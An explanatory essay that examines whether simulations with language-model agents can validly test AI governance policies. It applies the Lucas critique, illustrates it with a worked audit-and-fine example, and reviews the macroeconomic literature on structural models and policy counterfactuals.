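# Can simulations populated by language model agents validly evaluate AI governance policies?

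## What the simulations do and what the Lucas critique says

AI governance is the mix of laws, standards, audits and market arrangements that societies use to try to steer how companies develop and use artificial intelligence. Many of these instruments are new and others are still proposals, so an official who wants to know what a licensing scheme or a heavier fine would do has few past cases to study. Some researchers instead write simulations in which companies, regulators, insurers or consumers face a proposed rule. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates each participant's decisions. The researchers run the simulation with and without the rule and interpret the difference as the rule's effect. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) recommends using such simulations in the early stages of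 policy planning to support decision-makers, never to replace them.

By the 1970s, economists had built large statistical models that forecast the economy well, and they used the same models to compare policies. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model's good forecasts are no evidence that it can compare policies, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. This objection, the Lucas critique, applies directly to language model agents, which learned how people behave from text written under older rules.

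### How a simulation works

The method descends from agent-based modelling, in which a researcher writes if-then rules by hand for many simple actors and observes the pattern their interactions produce. Accounts of agent-based modelling usually start with Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation from the early 1970s. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recount two criticisms of such models in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*: the rules were too crude to represent human decisions, and the models made too little use of empirical data. Language models seemed to offer a solution to the first problem because they can read a situation described in ordinary language and give reasons for their responses. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that they make the second problem worse.

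A language model agent is a language model with an assigned role, situation and set of possible actions. A program repeatedly prompts it to choose what to do. The agent's persona is the text that describes whom it represents. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) lists what else a policy simulation needs: an environment with a current state, such as the level of compliance; rules for implementing and enforcing the policy; and measures of the outcome.

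Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, built a simulation that has all these parts. They asked whether companies would adopt AI tools more readily if they could insure against damage from the tools, such as deleted files or corrupted records. Insurance is a market arrangement, not a law, but the experiment is set up as a test of a law would be, comparing a world that has the new institution with one that doesn't.

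The simulated economy has 300 firms in eleven industries. Each firm's persona is mostly numbers: its cash and assets, and scores between 0 and 1 for traits such as risk tolerance, urgency about technology and organisational inertia. Other researchers write personas as short biographies or take them from real datasets. The agent also receives the policy as text. In a test of a law, the text might state the fine for releasing an untested model. In this simulation, it is a few fields in the message to each firm, which describe the available insurance in one world and mark it as unavailable in the other.

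At each decision, the program sends the firm's profile, its recent losses, its neighbours' behaviour and the state of the market to Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba. The model must answer in a fixed format. When a firm is considering an AI tool, the answer contains a yes or no, a readiness score between 0 and 1, a choice from up to three visible vendors, a contract length and a reason. Other prompts cover renewing a contract, buying insurance, giving up AI and negotiating a price. Ordinary code then checks the answer. The firm adopts the tool only if the model answered yes and the score clears a threshold that the researchers' equations set for that firm at that moment.

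A run lasts 100 rounds, each representing three days. In each round, vendors and insurers publish offers, firms choose and bargain, and the program settles the accounts. The losses come from a separate exercise in which an AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up folders and drafting emails. An automatic checker flagged 5,796 of these tasks as incidents. The program converts the incidents into monetary losses and uses the same incidents in both worlds.

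The outcome is an aggregate over all firms. On average over three pairs of runs, 84.38% of firms with insurance available and 74.97% without it used AI at the end of the run. The gap in the individual pairs was 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 percentage points. An average of 4.33 firms went bankrupt without insurance and 1.33 with it.

Designs differ in how much they leave to the language model. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate the market around AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete. Their language model agents play only institutions, including six developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder, and make decisions once per simulated month. The 51 groups of consumers follow fixed formulas. The regulator agent has access to public scores and reported incidents but not to the developers' true capabilities. In the simulation, keeping benchmark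 questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and users' experience for most benchmarks but widened it for a few. Dave and colleagues present this result as a hypothesis for others to test, not a prediction.

### Checks on the insurance simulation

Yuan and colleagues make a larger claim, that insurance speeds up adoption, and they checked their simulation extensively. Some checks test the program itself, such as whether firms ever saw more than three vendors, which the code prevents. Others compare the simulated market with textbook patterns. Adoption follows an S-curve almost perfectly, as the theory of how innovations spread predicts. But the researchers' equations already push the curve towards that shape, because they lower most firms' adoption threshold as the simulated year goes on and as neighbours adopt.

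The closest comparison with real companies uses official statistics from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In the simulation, digital industries adopt AI about ten rounds earlier than the rest, and in about six out of ten of the later rounds, large firms are ahead of medium ones and medium ones ahead of small. Both orderings match Eurostat's figures, but the comparison covers which firms adopt AI, not how insurance affects adoption. No check uses data on how real firms respond to insurance against AI failures. The closest evidence is an analogue that Yuan and colleagues cite, a field experiment in Ghana in which rainfall insurance led farmers to invest more in risky production.

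Part of the headline effect also comes from the code. It slightly lowers the threshold for adoption wherever insurance exists, and in the world without insurance it reduces the influence of neighbouring adopters by a fifth. Fourteen sensitivity runs vary prices, losses, network density and other settings but not these terms, so the results do not separate Qwen's response to insurance from the effect of the code. When Yuan and colleagues kept the insurance but replaced the language model with hand-written decision rules, adoption ended at 75.84%. That change moved adoption by 8.5 points, nearly as much as introducing insurance did. Only data on real firms could show whether the model or the rules better match how firms decide.

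Insured firms in this simulation also cannot start taking less care, because both worlds contain the same incidents. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exercise a "controlled proof of concept". But a standard worry about any kind of insurance is that a firm will take less care once somebody else pays for its accidents, and the new arrangement itself would cause that change in behaviour.

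### What validity means here

A simulation can only be valid for some purpose. Larooij and Törnberg take over a definition from the simulation scholar Robert Sargent: a simulation has operational validity if its output is accurate enough for the intended purpose, across the range of cases to which someone means to apply it. When the purpose is to evaluate a policy, the output that has to be accurate is a difference. Write B(old) for the share of real developers that comply under the present rules, B(new) for the share that would comply under the proposed ones, and S(old) and S(new) for the simulated shares. The policy test is valid if

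S(new) − S(old) ≈ B(new) − B(old).

A simulation that overstates compliance by ten percentage points under both sets of rules still passes, because it gets the difference between them right. It would fail if it reproduced today's compliance exactly but got the direction of the change under the new rules wrong.

Behavioural fidelity is a wider term for how closely simulated behaviour matches that of the people or organisations it represents, in level, spread and response to change. A policy test depends most on the response to change. Researchers often try to raise fidelity by calibration, which means adjusting a simulation to match data from real people or organisations. However, data collected under a single set of rules mainly constrain level and spread.

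Much of the literature has instead measured whether simulated behaviour seems plausible. Larooij and Törnberg found many studies that relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the agents seemed "believable". *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), which deals with simulated online communities, similarly argues that researchers have asked whether the interaction is plausible and paid less attention to which causal claims about an intervention it can support. For example, a simulated compliance officer might write a convincing memo about a new fine but pair it with a decision that no real company would make.

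Matching how people behave under existing rules is a harder test than sounding like them, but passing it does not show that a simulation can predict behaviour under new rules. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, give the example of a barometer, which predicts the weather without causing it. Moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) similarly warns that a simulation with plausible behaviour but the wrong mechanism may fail under counterfactual conditions, meaning situations that have not occurred. A proposed AI rule would create such a situation.

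A match with the past can also be misleading if the model's training data included the experiment or outcome it has to predict, a problem called contamination. The model may then repeat that material. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, reports that researchers rarely score such simulations against real outcomes.

### The argument of 1976

The economists whom Lucas criticised had data on real outcomes. In 1958 A. W. Phillips reported that in Britain, between 1861 and 1957, wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Others took this pattern, which became known as the Phillips curve, to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The econometric models of the day, which were systems of equations fitted to past data, contained such a trade-off and implied that it would last.

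Lucas starts from a producer who sees the price of his own product go up. If only his price has risen, he gains by producing more. If all prices have risen, he gains nothing, because whatever he buys costs more as well. He cannot observe the general price level directly, so he falls back on the inflation he has come to expect and treats part of any surprise as good news about his own market. In a simple version of the model this gives

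output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where b is a positive number. Say that b is 0.5, that inflation has averaged 2% for decades, and that everyone expects 2%. Output will then be 1% above trend in a year with 4% inflation, and an economist who plots the data will find a steady, dependable slope. A government that acts on the slope and holds inflation at 4% gets its extra output only until people expect 4%. After that the bracket is zero. The expected 2% was in the data all along, inside the constant term of the fitted line, and the old policy had put it there.

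A fitted line of this sort is a reduced-form relationship, meaning a statistical regularity between observed quantities that does not separate people's aims from the rules they faced. A policy regime is the standing set of rules people adapt to, together with the way the authorities enforce them. The Lucas critique is the argument that relationships estimated under one policy regime can change when the regime changes, because people adapt to the change.

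In symbols, the standard method described the economy by

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here y is the state of the economy, x the quantities that policy sets, ε a random shock, and θ a list of numbers that govern behaviour, such as the share of extra income that households spend. The function F turns this period's state into the next. An analyst estimates θ from past data, feeds in different paths for x and compares the results, which makes sense only if θ stays where it was. But θ summarises people's decisions, and people decide with an eye to what they expect the government to do. Lucas therefore wrote policy itself as a rule, xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ), where λ stands for the settings of the rule and η for random departures from it, and he rewrote the economy as

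yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ).

A policy change is a change in λ, which alters x and also shifts θ. An analyst who holds θ at its old value captures the direct effect of the change in x but misses how behavior adapts.

As long as λ does not change, the old equation can still forecast well, which is why Lucas could praise the forecasters and dismiss their policy simulations in the same essay. He thought the errors in those simulations could be large. He reworked a study by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson of how firms respond to an investment tax credit, which had assumed that firms expect any credit to be permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to invest sooner. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, kept the size of the credit fixed, and varied only firms' expectations. He calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit stimulates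 investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then present for one, the factor is about 4.5.

### An example with audits and fines

The same thing can happen with an AI rule. Suppose that a law requires developers to test their models before release, and that the cost of complying differs between developers, spread evenly from 0 to 10 million dollars. A developer that skips the tests saves this cost and risks an audit. If the regulator audits with probability p and the fine is f million, the expected penalty is p × f, and a developer complies if its cost is below that. The share of developers that comply is therefore

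share = p × f / 10,

up to a maximum of 100%.

For years the regulator has audited one developer in five. With a fine of 20 million, the expected penalty is 4 million, and 40% of developers comply. The fine has varied a little, and an analyst has noticed that compliance has risen by 2 percentage points with each extra million, from 30% at 15 million to 50% at 25 million. Now the legislature wants to double the fine to 40 million. At 2 points per million, the extra 20 million would add 40 points, so the analyst forecasts 80% compliance.

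The new regime also changes enforcement, perhaps because cases with so much at stake take the regulator twice as long. The audit probability falls to 0.1, so the expected penalty is still 0.1 × 40 = 4 million, and compliance stays at 40%.

| | Audit probability | Fine (millions) | Expected penalty (millions) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old regime | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 40% |
| Analyst's forecast | 0.2, by implication | 40 | 8 | 80% |
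| New regime | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 40% |

The analyst measured the slope correctly. It is p/10, or 2 points per million at an audit probability of 0.2. The slope depended partly on the regulator's audit probability, although it looked like a measure of developers' sensitivity to fines alone. In Lucas's notation, the fine is x, the audit probability is λ, the slope is θ, and θ(λ) = λ/10. Under the new regime, the slope is 1 point per million, so a fine of 40 million gives the 40% that the legislature will see.

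More data of the same kind would not have helped, because no number of observations could show that the slope depended on the audit probability while that probability never changed. The analyst lacked identification, meaning data and assumptions that single out one explanation among those that fit the same observations. Economists' main remedy is a structural model, which derives behaviour from aims, constraints and beliefs, and derives it again when the rules change. Such a model rests on deep parameters, quantities such as the cost of compliance that economists assume policy does not change.

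Developers respond to the audit rate they expect. If they still expect one audit in five, 80% of them will comply at first, and the forecast will look accurate until they learn the actual rate. Lucas knew that people can be slow to adapt, but he did not think this justified relying on the old equations. He also thought that responses to a new policy become predictable only when people understand the rule behind it. If a government changes policy without announcing a rule, an analyst has no firm basis for a forecast.

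### The same problem in a language model agent

A language model agent could take the analyst's place in this example. The model learned from text such as company reports, news about fines, legal advice and forum arguments, all written when the regulator audited one developer in five. People writing at the time would often have remarked that higher fines made companies comply, but few would have mentioned the audit rate, since nobody had seen it change. An agent that has absorbed this association behaves as if its rule were "comply if the cost is below 0.2 × f". With a fine of 40 million in the prompt, simulated compliance rises to 80%, and the agents may well write sensible memos about the danger of heavy penalties.

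Another agent might have learned the rule behind the association, "comply if the cost is below p × f". If its prompt also gave the new audit rate, it would stay at 40%. Yet under the old regime the two agents comply in exactly the same cases, whatever the fine. Comparing them with historical behaviour therefore cannot distinguish them, however much data is used, and reading their memos may not either.

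*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) derives a general version of this result. A black-box learner fitted to behaviour under one regime is biased under another, and more data from the original regime do not remove the bias. However, the result concerns learners that have seen only one regime, whereas a large language model's training text covers many countries, periods and sets of rules, as well as a good deal of economics. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) therefore argues that agents able to reason about a changed environment are less exposed to the critique.

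An agent that reasons correctly about audits and fines could still give the wrong forecast, because real developers may not multiply p by f. Some may fear a fine of 40 million far more than its likelihood warrants, and others may ignore a regulator that has never visited them. Their θ(λ) would then differ from the agent's, although both respond to the change of regime. So anyone evaluating an AI policy with such a simulation has to know whether a change of regime shifts the agents' behaviour in the same direction, and by roughly the same amount, as it would shift the behaviour of real companies, regulators and users.

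## How macroeconomists answered the critique

Macroeconomists have worked on this problem for fifty years. Their main answer was the structural model, which recalculates people's behaviour under each new rule. Central banks now use such models routinely. Economists still disagree about how well these models solve the problem and how much the critique matters in practice. Some have looked for ways to compare policies with fewer assumptions.

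### Solving for behaviour again

In the audit law example, a structural analysis starts from the developers' aim of keeping their costs down and their choice between paying for the tests and risking a fine. The share that complies is then p × f / C, where p is the audit probability, f is the fine in millions and C is the highest cost of testing.

The analyst has to estimate the deep parameter, the maximum cost C, and compliance figures alone are not enough to do this. Under the old regime, compliance rose by 2 percentage points for each extra million in fines, so p / C is 0.02. An audit probability of 0.2 and a maximum cost of 10 million would produce that slope, but so would 0.1 and 5 million. The regulator's records show that it audited one developer in five, so p is 0.2 and C is 10 million.

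The analyst then changes the rule and solves for behaviour again. For a fine of 40 million and the lower audit rate, this gives the correct 40% instead of the trend line's 80%. The answer is correct because the formula, which comes from theory, includes p even though p had never varied in the data.

This calculation assumes developers know the new audit rate. Their expectations are harder to work out when the rate depends on their own behaviour. Suppose the regulator audits less as compliance improves, with probability 0.25 × (1 − share complying), while the fine stays at 40 million. If developers always expect last year's rate, and that rate was 20%, then 80% of them comply and the regulator audits only 5%. The next year they expect 5%, so only 20% comply and the audit rate returns to 20%. Compliance would swing between 80% and 20% indefinitely.

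Developers would presumably notice. John Muth proposed the assumption of rational expectations in 1961, and Lucas and others brought it into macroeconomics in the 1970s. Under this assumption, people's expectations match what the model itself predicts, given the information they have, so they make no systematic forecasting errors. Here, only an expected audit rate of 12.5% meets this condition. If developers expect that rate, the expected penalty is 5 million, half of them comply, and the regulator does audit 12.5%. The assumption also prevents the analyst from picking whatever beliefs make the model fit. But it describes people who already understand the new regime, and they may not in the first years of a law.

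Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models apply this method to a whole economy. They are dynamic because decisions today depend on expectations about tomorrow, and stochastic because random shocks hit the economy. General equilibrium means that households, firms and the government respond to one another and that all markets have to balance at once. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built an influential early model of this kind in 1982. Later versions, called New Keynesian, added prices that adjust slowly, so that monetary policy affects output as well as inflation. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us about Policy Counterfactuals?*, use the textbook version as an illustration. Without its shocks, it has three equations:

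output = expected output − (1/γ) × (interest rate − expected inflation)

inflation = κ × output + β × expected inflation

interest rate = φ × inflation

All quantities are deviations from their normal level, and "expected" refers to the next period. The first equation describes households, which spend less today when saving pays more, and γ measures their reluctance to shift spending over time. The second describes firms, which raise prices when demand is high or when they expect inflation. κ measures how strongly they respond to demand, and β measures how much weight they give to the future. The third is the central bank's rule. To evaluate a tougher central bank, an economist raises φ, holds γ, κ and β fixed, and solves for the path on which everyone's expectations come true.

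### Parameters that drift

The answer depends on γ, κ and β staying the same when φ changes. Economists have doubted this most for κ, because it contains an assumption about how often firms change their prices.

Most New Keynesian models take this assumption from a 1983 paper by Guillermo Calvo. Each quarter, every firm has the same fixed chance of being able to set a new price, however long ago it last did so. If the chance is 25%, a price lasts four quarters on average. The assumption is popular because economists don't have to track each firm's history, but it doesn't explain why a firm would wait. A year-old price does little harm when inflation is 2%, but when inflation is 10%, it is about a tenth too low, and the firm will want to reprice more often. Inflation depends on monetary policy, so the Calvo parameter probably depends on the policy that the model is supposed to evaluate.

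Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, looked for such changes in American data. They took the term "structural" from Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1962 reserved it for parameters that an intervention leaves unchanged. They fitted a medium-sized DSGE model to 184 quarters of data and allowed some of its parameters to drift over time. Households and firms in the model were aware of the drift. The central bank's response to inflation changed a great deal, as other economists had already found. The response was slightly above 1 for most of the period before the mid-1970s and reached 6 in one quarter of the early 1980s, after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve.

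The pricing parameters also changed over time, which they should not have done if they were structural. The average time before firms reconsidered their prices was long in the late 1950s, fell quickly in the 1960s and lengthened again from the late 1970s. It tended to be short when inflation was rising and long when inflation was falling, as we would expect if firms choose when to reprice. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez concluded that economists should study more closely models in which firms make that choice.

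They also doubted that other parameters are fixed, including those that describe technology. When the price of an input rises, companies look for techniques that use less of it. The audit example has the same weakness. A strict testing law might create a market for specialist testing firms, which could lower the highest cost of compliance from 10 million to 8 million. The structural forecast of 40% would then be too low, because the correct figure would be 0.1 × 40 / 8, or 50%.

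But an estimate can drift even when people themselves have not changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez show this with an invented economy of young and old households whose patience is constant. An econometrician who models them as a single household that lives forever will get an estimate of patience that moves with the age structure of the population. The drift in pricing could have a similar cause. Their model leaves out energy prices, for instance, and assumes that the typical size of shocks never changes, so the pricing parameters may have absorbed changes in both.

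Schorfheide (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, found the timing less convincing. The estimated chance that a firm cannot reset its price in a given quarter was lowest in 1965, many years before the central bank's inflation target peaked. He also asked whether the drift would have misled anyone about policy. He imagined three econometricians who each fit the same kind of model to a different period, 1955–1969, 1970–1979 or 1987–2004. Their estimates of that chance are 0.78, 0.57 and 0.79, so prices last about 4.5, 2.3 and 4.8 quarters. All else equal, the drop from 0.78 to 0.57 would make inflation respond about five times as strongly to firms' costs.

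Everything else was not equal, because many other estimates shifted too. In Schorfheide's simulation of a surprise quarter-point interest rate cut, the three econometricians would have reached much the same conclusion about its effect on output and inflation. The agreement may partly reflect imprecise estimates, since the 1970s sample has only 39 quarters. Still, the exercise illustrates that a parameter can drift a good deal without changing the answer to a particular policy question.

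DSGE models often contain a term for how willing households are to work, which economists let vary at random to account for changes in hours worked that the model cannot otherwise explain. In another, less reassuring calculation, Schorfheide computed this term from American data for 1949 to 2003 and compared it with the tax rate on labour income. A 1% rise in the tax rate was followed by a rise of about 1% in the supposed willingness to work. A higher tax is unlikely to make people keener to work, so the term probably stands in for something that the model omits and that responds to policy.

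*New Keynesian Models: Not Yet Useful for Policy Analysis* (2009), by V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan, centres on this kind of problem. It criticises a model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters that many central banks had taken as a starting point. The model explains part of the movement in wages and hours by a random shock that has at least two interpretations. Unions may have gained bargaining power and pushed wages up, in which case a government has a reason to counteract the loss of jobs. Or people may have come to value free time more, in which case it has no such reason. The data fit both interpretations equally well. The paper also objects to the assumption that firms which cannot reset their prices raise them automatically with past inflation, because records of individual prices show many that do not move for months. It argues that economists had added such features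 to improve the fit, and that a better fit obtained this way does not make a model safer for comparing policies.

### How much the critique matters in practice

If every old relationship broke down whenever policy changed, economists would have to rely on structural models despite these faults. Many Keynesians, whose models Lucas had attacked, did not accept that policy changes had this effect. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how these Keynesians treated the critique as a claim about particular equations, to be checked against data.

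Economists usually test the critique by finding a date when policy demonstrably changed and checking whether an equation for private behaviour changed with it. If the equation did not change, econometricians call it super exogenous. For *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay and recorded the evidence each offered. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also tested the demand for money in Britain for super exogeneity. The result went against the critique, and they reported that numerous other studies had found the same for other relationships.

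Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested whether the kind of model Lucas recommended was more stable than the kind he criticised. They compared two kinds of equations for inflation and output in the United States from 1966 to 1997. Backward-looking equations use only past values, as the models that Lucas criticised did. Forward-looking equations include what people expect, as he recommended. The backward-looking equations accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of that in output. The forward-looking ones accounted for practically none, although this measure is somewhat unfair to them because of the way economists estimate them. Estrella and Fuhrer then tested for breaks at three dates when the Federal Reserve had changed its procedures or its chairman. Some forward-looking models were less stable than their backward-looking counterparts.

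This result is possible because a model built on aims and expectations can get either of them wrong, and its parameters will then also shift when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that nobody can know in advance which kind of model will remain stable under a new policy regime.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain why the old equations had seemed so stable. He simulated an economy in which the critique is true by construction, because households and firms look ahead and know the central bank's rule. He then changed the rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had changed its own, fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data, and tested it for a break. The fitted model usually appeared stable.

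The critique can therefore be true and still have little visible effect, either because the policy change was small or because behaviour depends only weakly on the policy rule. Rudebusch's calculations show how much the second reason matters. In an extremely forward-looking version of one model, the coefficient linking this quarter's output to last quarter's varied by 0.28 across three plausible policy rules, and by 0.42 when he made spending twice as sensitive to interest rates. The changes were much smaller in versions closer to the usual estimates.

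An equation may also appear stable because the test is too weak to detect a break. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) used an artificial economy in which the critique matters a great deal, and found that the super exogeneity test could not detect it in samples of realistic size. Rudebusch replied that Lindé's economy belonged to a type that reproduces real fluctuations poorly, and that its central bank controlled the money supply, whereas the Federal Reserve's behaviour is easier to describe in terms of its interest rate.

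In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) addressed this objection by simulating a New Keynesian economy with an interest rate rule. They generated 82 quarters of data with a central bank that responds weakly to inflation and 61 with one that responds strongly, and repeated this 20,000 times. The standard test detected the break in the output and inflation equations in no more than 10% of cases. The test assumes that the variance of the unexplained part of the data is the same before and after the policy change, but the change itself had reduced that variance by more than half in both equations. When they allowed for this, the test detected the break about five times as often.

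They then returned to American data for 1960 to 2005. The standard test showed no break in the equations for output and inflation, but the corrected test showed a break in both. Their correction helps most when the old policy was too weak to prevent self-fulfilling swings in inflation. Many economists, though not all, believe this was true of the 1970s. When they simulated a milder change, from a firm response to a firmer one, the two tests gave more similar results.

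These studies give little reason to rely on old relationships. Some of the stability that economists reported in the 1990s came from tests that would have missed a break. Rudebusch's point that a small change in policy may do little damage still holds, but it doesn't extend to large changes. Estrella and Fuhrer themselves warned that an equation that has held through every past change may not hold through the next.

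### Answers that need less structure

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha turned the point about small changes into a method in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003). A central bank never follows its rule exactly, and people are used to small deviations. As long as a new deviation looks like the old ones, people have no reason to suspect a new rule, and an equation fitted to past data should still forecast well. Leeper and Zha therefore compare the size of the surprises an intervention requires with the usual size of past surprises. In the audit example, the fine had ranged from 15 to 25 million while the audit rate stayed at one in five, so an analyst could safely use the old slope to predict the effect of a fine of 22 million. A fine of 40 million with slower enforcement is not modest, so the old slope might not predict its effect.

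The method therefore applies only while people still believe in the old rule, but Lucas was interested in lasting changes that people understand. McKay and Wolf found a way to study some of these changes without a full structural model. They still use past policy surprises, but distinguish them by timing. A central bank can surprise people by raising interest rates today, or by announcing today that it will raise them next year. If economists have measured the effects of both kinds of surprise, they can combine them to imitate a new rule.

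A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose oil becomes more expensive and the effects last two years. Under the old rule, the central bank raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation above normal. Inflation is 3 points above normal in the first year and 2 in the second, so the interest rate is 4.5 and then 3 points above normal. Economists want to know what would have happened under a tougher rule that raises the rate by 2 points instead of 1.5.

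The economists have learned from past surprises that an extra point on this year's interest rate lowers this year's inflation by half a point. An extra point on next year's rate, if people know about it now, lowers inflation by half a point in both years. They look for a pair of increases that satisfies the new rule in both years, and find that half a point in each year does. Inflation is then 2.5 points above normal in the first year and 1.75 in the second, and the interest rate is 5 and 3.5, twice as high, as the rule requires.

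An older method, which Christopher Sims and Zha proposed in 1995, uses only the first kind of surprise. The central bank surprises people each year so that the new rule holds. In the first year, firms do not know that next year's rate will also be higher, so they raise prices more, and the bank has to react more strongly.

| Points above normal | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 |
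|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Tougher rule, known from the start | 2.5 | 1.75 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Tougher rule, imposed by yearly surprises | 2.625 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 3.5 |

The gap between the last two rows is the part of the Lucas critique that the older method misses. McKay and Wolf prove that their method gives the right answer in a large family of models, including many of the DSGE models that central banks use, so an economist does not have to know which model in the family is true.

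The proof needs two main assumptions. First, effects are proportional, so a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, and a cut works like a rise in reverse. The method therefore suits changes in how a central bank reacts to ups and downs better than changes in the normal state of the economy, such as a new inflation target. Second, people care only about the interest rate path they expect, not about why the central bank chose it. This fails if the central bank knows something that others do not. Firms then also learn from a rise in interest rates that the bank is worried about inflation, and how much they learn depends on the rule.

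The method also needs a great deal of evidence. Studying an effect that lasts for twenty quarters requires evidence on twenty kinds of surprise, from rate changes this quarter to changes that people expect in five years. McKay and Wolf had evidence on two, a brief rise in interest rates and a gradual one. They chose the combination that came closest to each new rule. For a shock to investment, this worked well for several rules, including one that targets output and one that targets total spending in the economy, but badly for a rule that holds the interest rate constant.

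Even with the right method, the measured effects are uncertain, but policymakers commonly treat them as exact. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) examines the consequences of this habit by comparing two ways of choosing a path for interest rates. In the common approach, the policymaker takes the best estimate of each effect and picks the path that would be ideal if the estimates were exact. In the Bayesian approach, the policymaker weights every plausible effect by its probability and picks the path that does best on average.

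In simulations based on American data, the Bayesian choice had the lower expected loss for at least 95% of the plausible values of the effects. The typical shortfall from the ideal policy was almost eight times as large under the common approach, which uses best estimates, as under the Bayesian one when the central bank acted by surprise, and three times as large when it announced its plans. Kitagawa and Martinalli also calculated the policy that each approach would have produced for the Federal Reserve at the start of 2006. The Bayesian policy was to raise rates at first and then partly lower them, whether or not the Fed announced its plans. The policy based on best estimates changed shape and even direction depending on whether there was an announcement. Without an announcement, both policies involved large surprises several quarters in a row. People would probably have stopped being surprised,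 so this was not a modest intervention in Leeper and Zha's sense.

### What a simulator would have to show

These disputes are about interest rates and prices, but they suggest that anyone who builds a simulation to compare AI policies should be able to list what stays fixed when the rule changes, whatever generates the simulated behaviour. For a small DSGE model, the list contains only γ, κ and β. For the insurance simulation by Yuan and colleagues, it includes the firms' scores for risk tolerance and inertia, most of the researchers' equations for the adoption threshold, and the many numbers set by Qwen's training. Nobody can tell by looking at those numbers which represent a company's aims and which represent habits that companies formed under older rules. The parameter κ mixed the two in a similar way, but economists knew which equation to suspect.

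Each item on the list should come with a reason to think the new rule won't change it. Under Hurwicz's definition, the answer depends on the intervention. The Calvo parameter may be steady enough for a study of slightly higher interest rates but not for a study of high inflation. The cost of testing a model may not change in the first year after a law, but it may well fall once testing becomes an industry. Where several versions of a rule have existed, researchers can estimate the supposedly fixed quantity under each and see whether it changes. If it does, they can check whether the predicted effect of the policy changes too, as in Schorfheide's exercise.

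The less a new rule resembles past ones, the more a forecast of its effects depends on these reasons. Predicting the effect of a slightly higher fine under familiar enforcement needs little theory, because past variation in fines already shows it. For an announced change in how often a regulator audits, something like McKay and Wolf's method might work, if there were enough past surprises of the right kinds and if developers cared only about the audits they expected. A country that has never required licenses for advanced models has no past surprises to measure, and introducing the requirement would also change the normal state of the industry, which their method handles poorly. A forecast for such a rule rests almost entirely on the claim that the simulator represents aims, constraints and expectations correctly. A few successful comparisons with earlier laws would be weak support for that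 claim, since the standard test missed most of the breaks in Lubik and Surico's simulations even with 143 quarters of data in each.

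## The view that agents which reason can adapt to new rules

Some economists think that language model agents, unlike the agents in older simulations, can read a new rule and work out what somebody in their position would now do. On this view, an economist no longer has to write down how people will re-plan when the rule changes, as a structural model requires. John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning take this position in the February 2026 version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They call such an agent *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational actor of economic theory. Researchers give it money, information and preferences, put it in a situation and see what it chooses.

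They briefly discuss the Lucas critique and consider language model agents less susceptible to it than conventional agent-based models, whose hand-written rules can't respond to a changed environment. They offer no test of this claim. They also declare financial interests. Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and all three have a stake in Expected Parrot, whose open-source software runs their simulations.

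The argument claims that agents change their behaviour under a new rule, so that S(new) differs from S(old), and that they change it as real actors would, so that S(new) − S(old) is close to B(new) − B(old). The ability to reason might be enough for the first claim to hold, but the second also depends on what the model has learned about the people it represents.

### What a model can learn from text

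Horton, Filippas and Manning think that a language model has learned a great deal from two kinds of text in its training data. The first is published social science, much of which is included, with its theories and experimental results. The second is a far larger body of text in which people go about their lives, such as news, reviews, negotiations, and arguments about what to buy or whether to take a job. This second kind contained economic knowledge long before there were economists. For example, the Book of Proverbs describes a buyer who disparages the goods and then boasts about the bargain, which shows why a seller shouldn't take a buyer's word for what something is worth.

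Economists usually distrust what people say and prefer to watch what they do, but a language model learns mostly from what people say. Horton, Filippas and Manning reply that much of the text consists of people explaining to third parties how they really approached a negotiation, or recording what they bought, and not just of people misstating their intentions to the other side of a deal. For an AI policy test, this reply holds only as far as companies' actual decisions are on record, and companies publish a lot about their commitment to safety but rarely release records of the meetings where they decided to skip a test.

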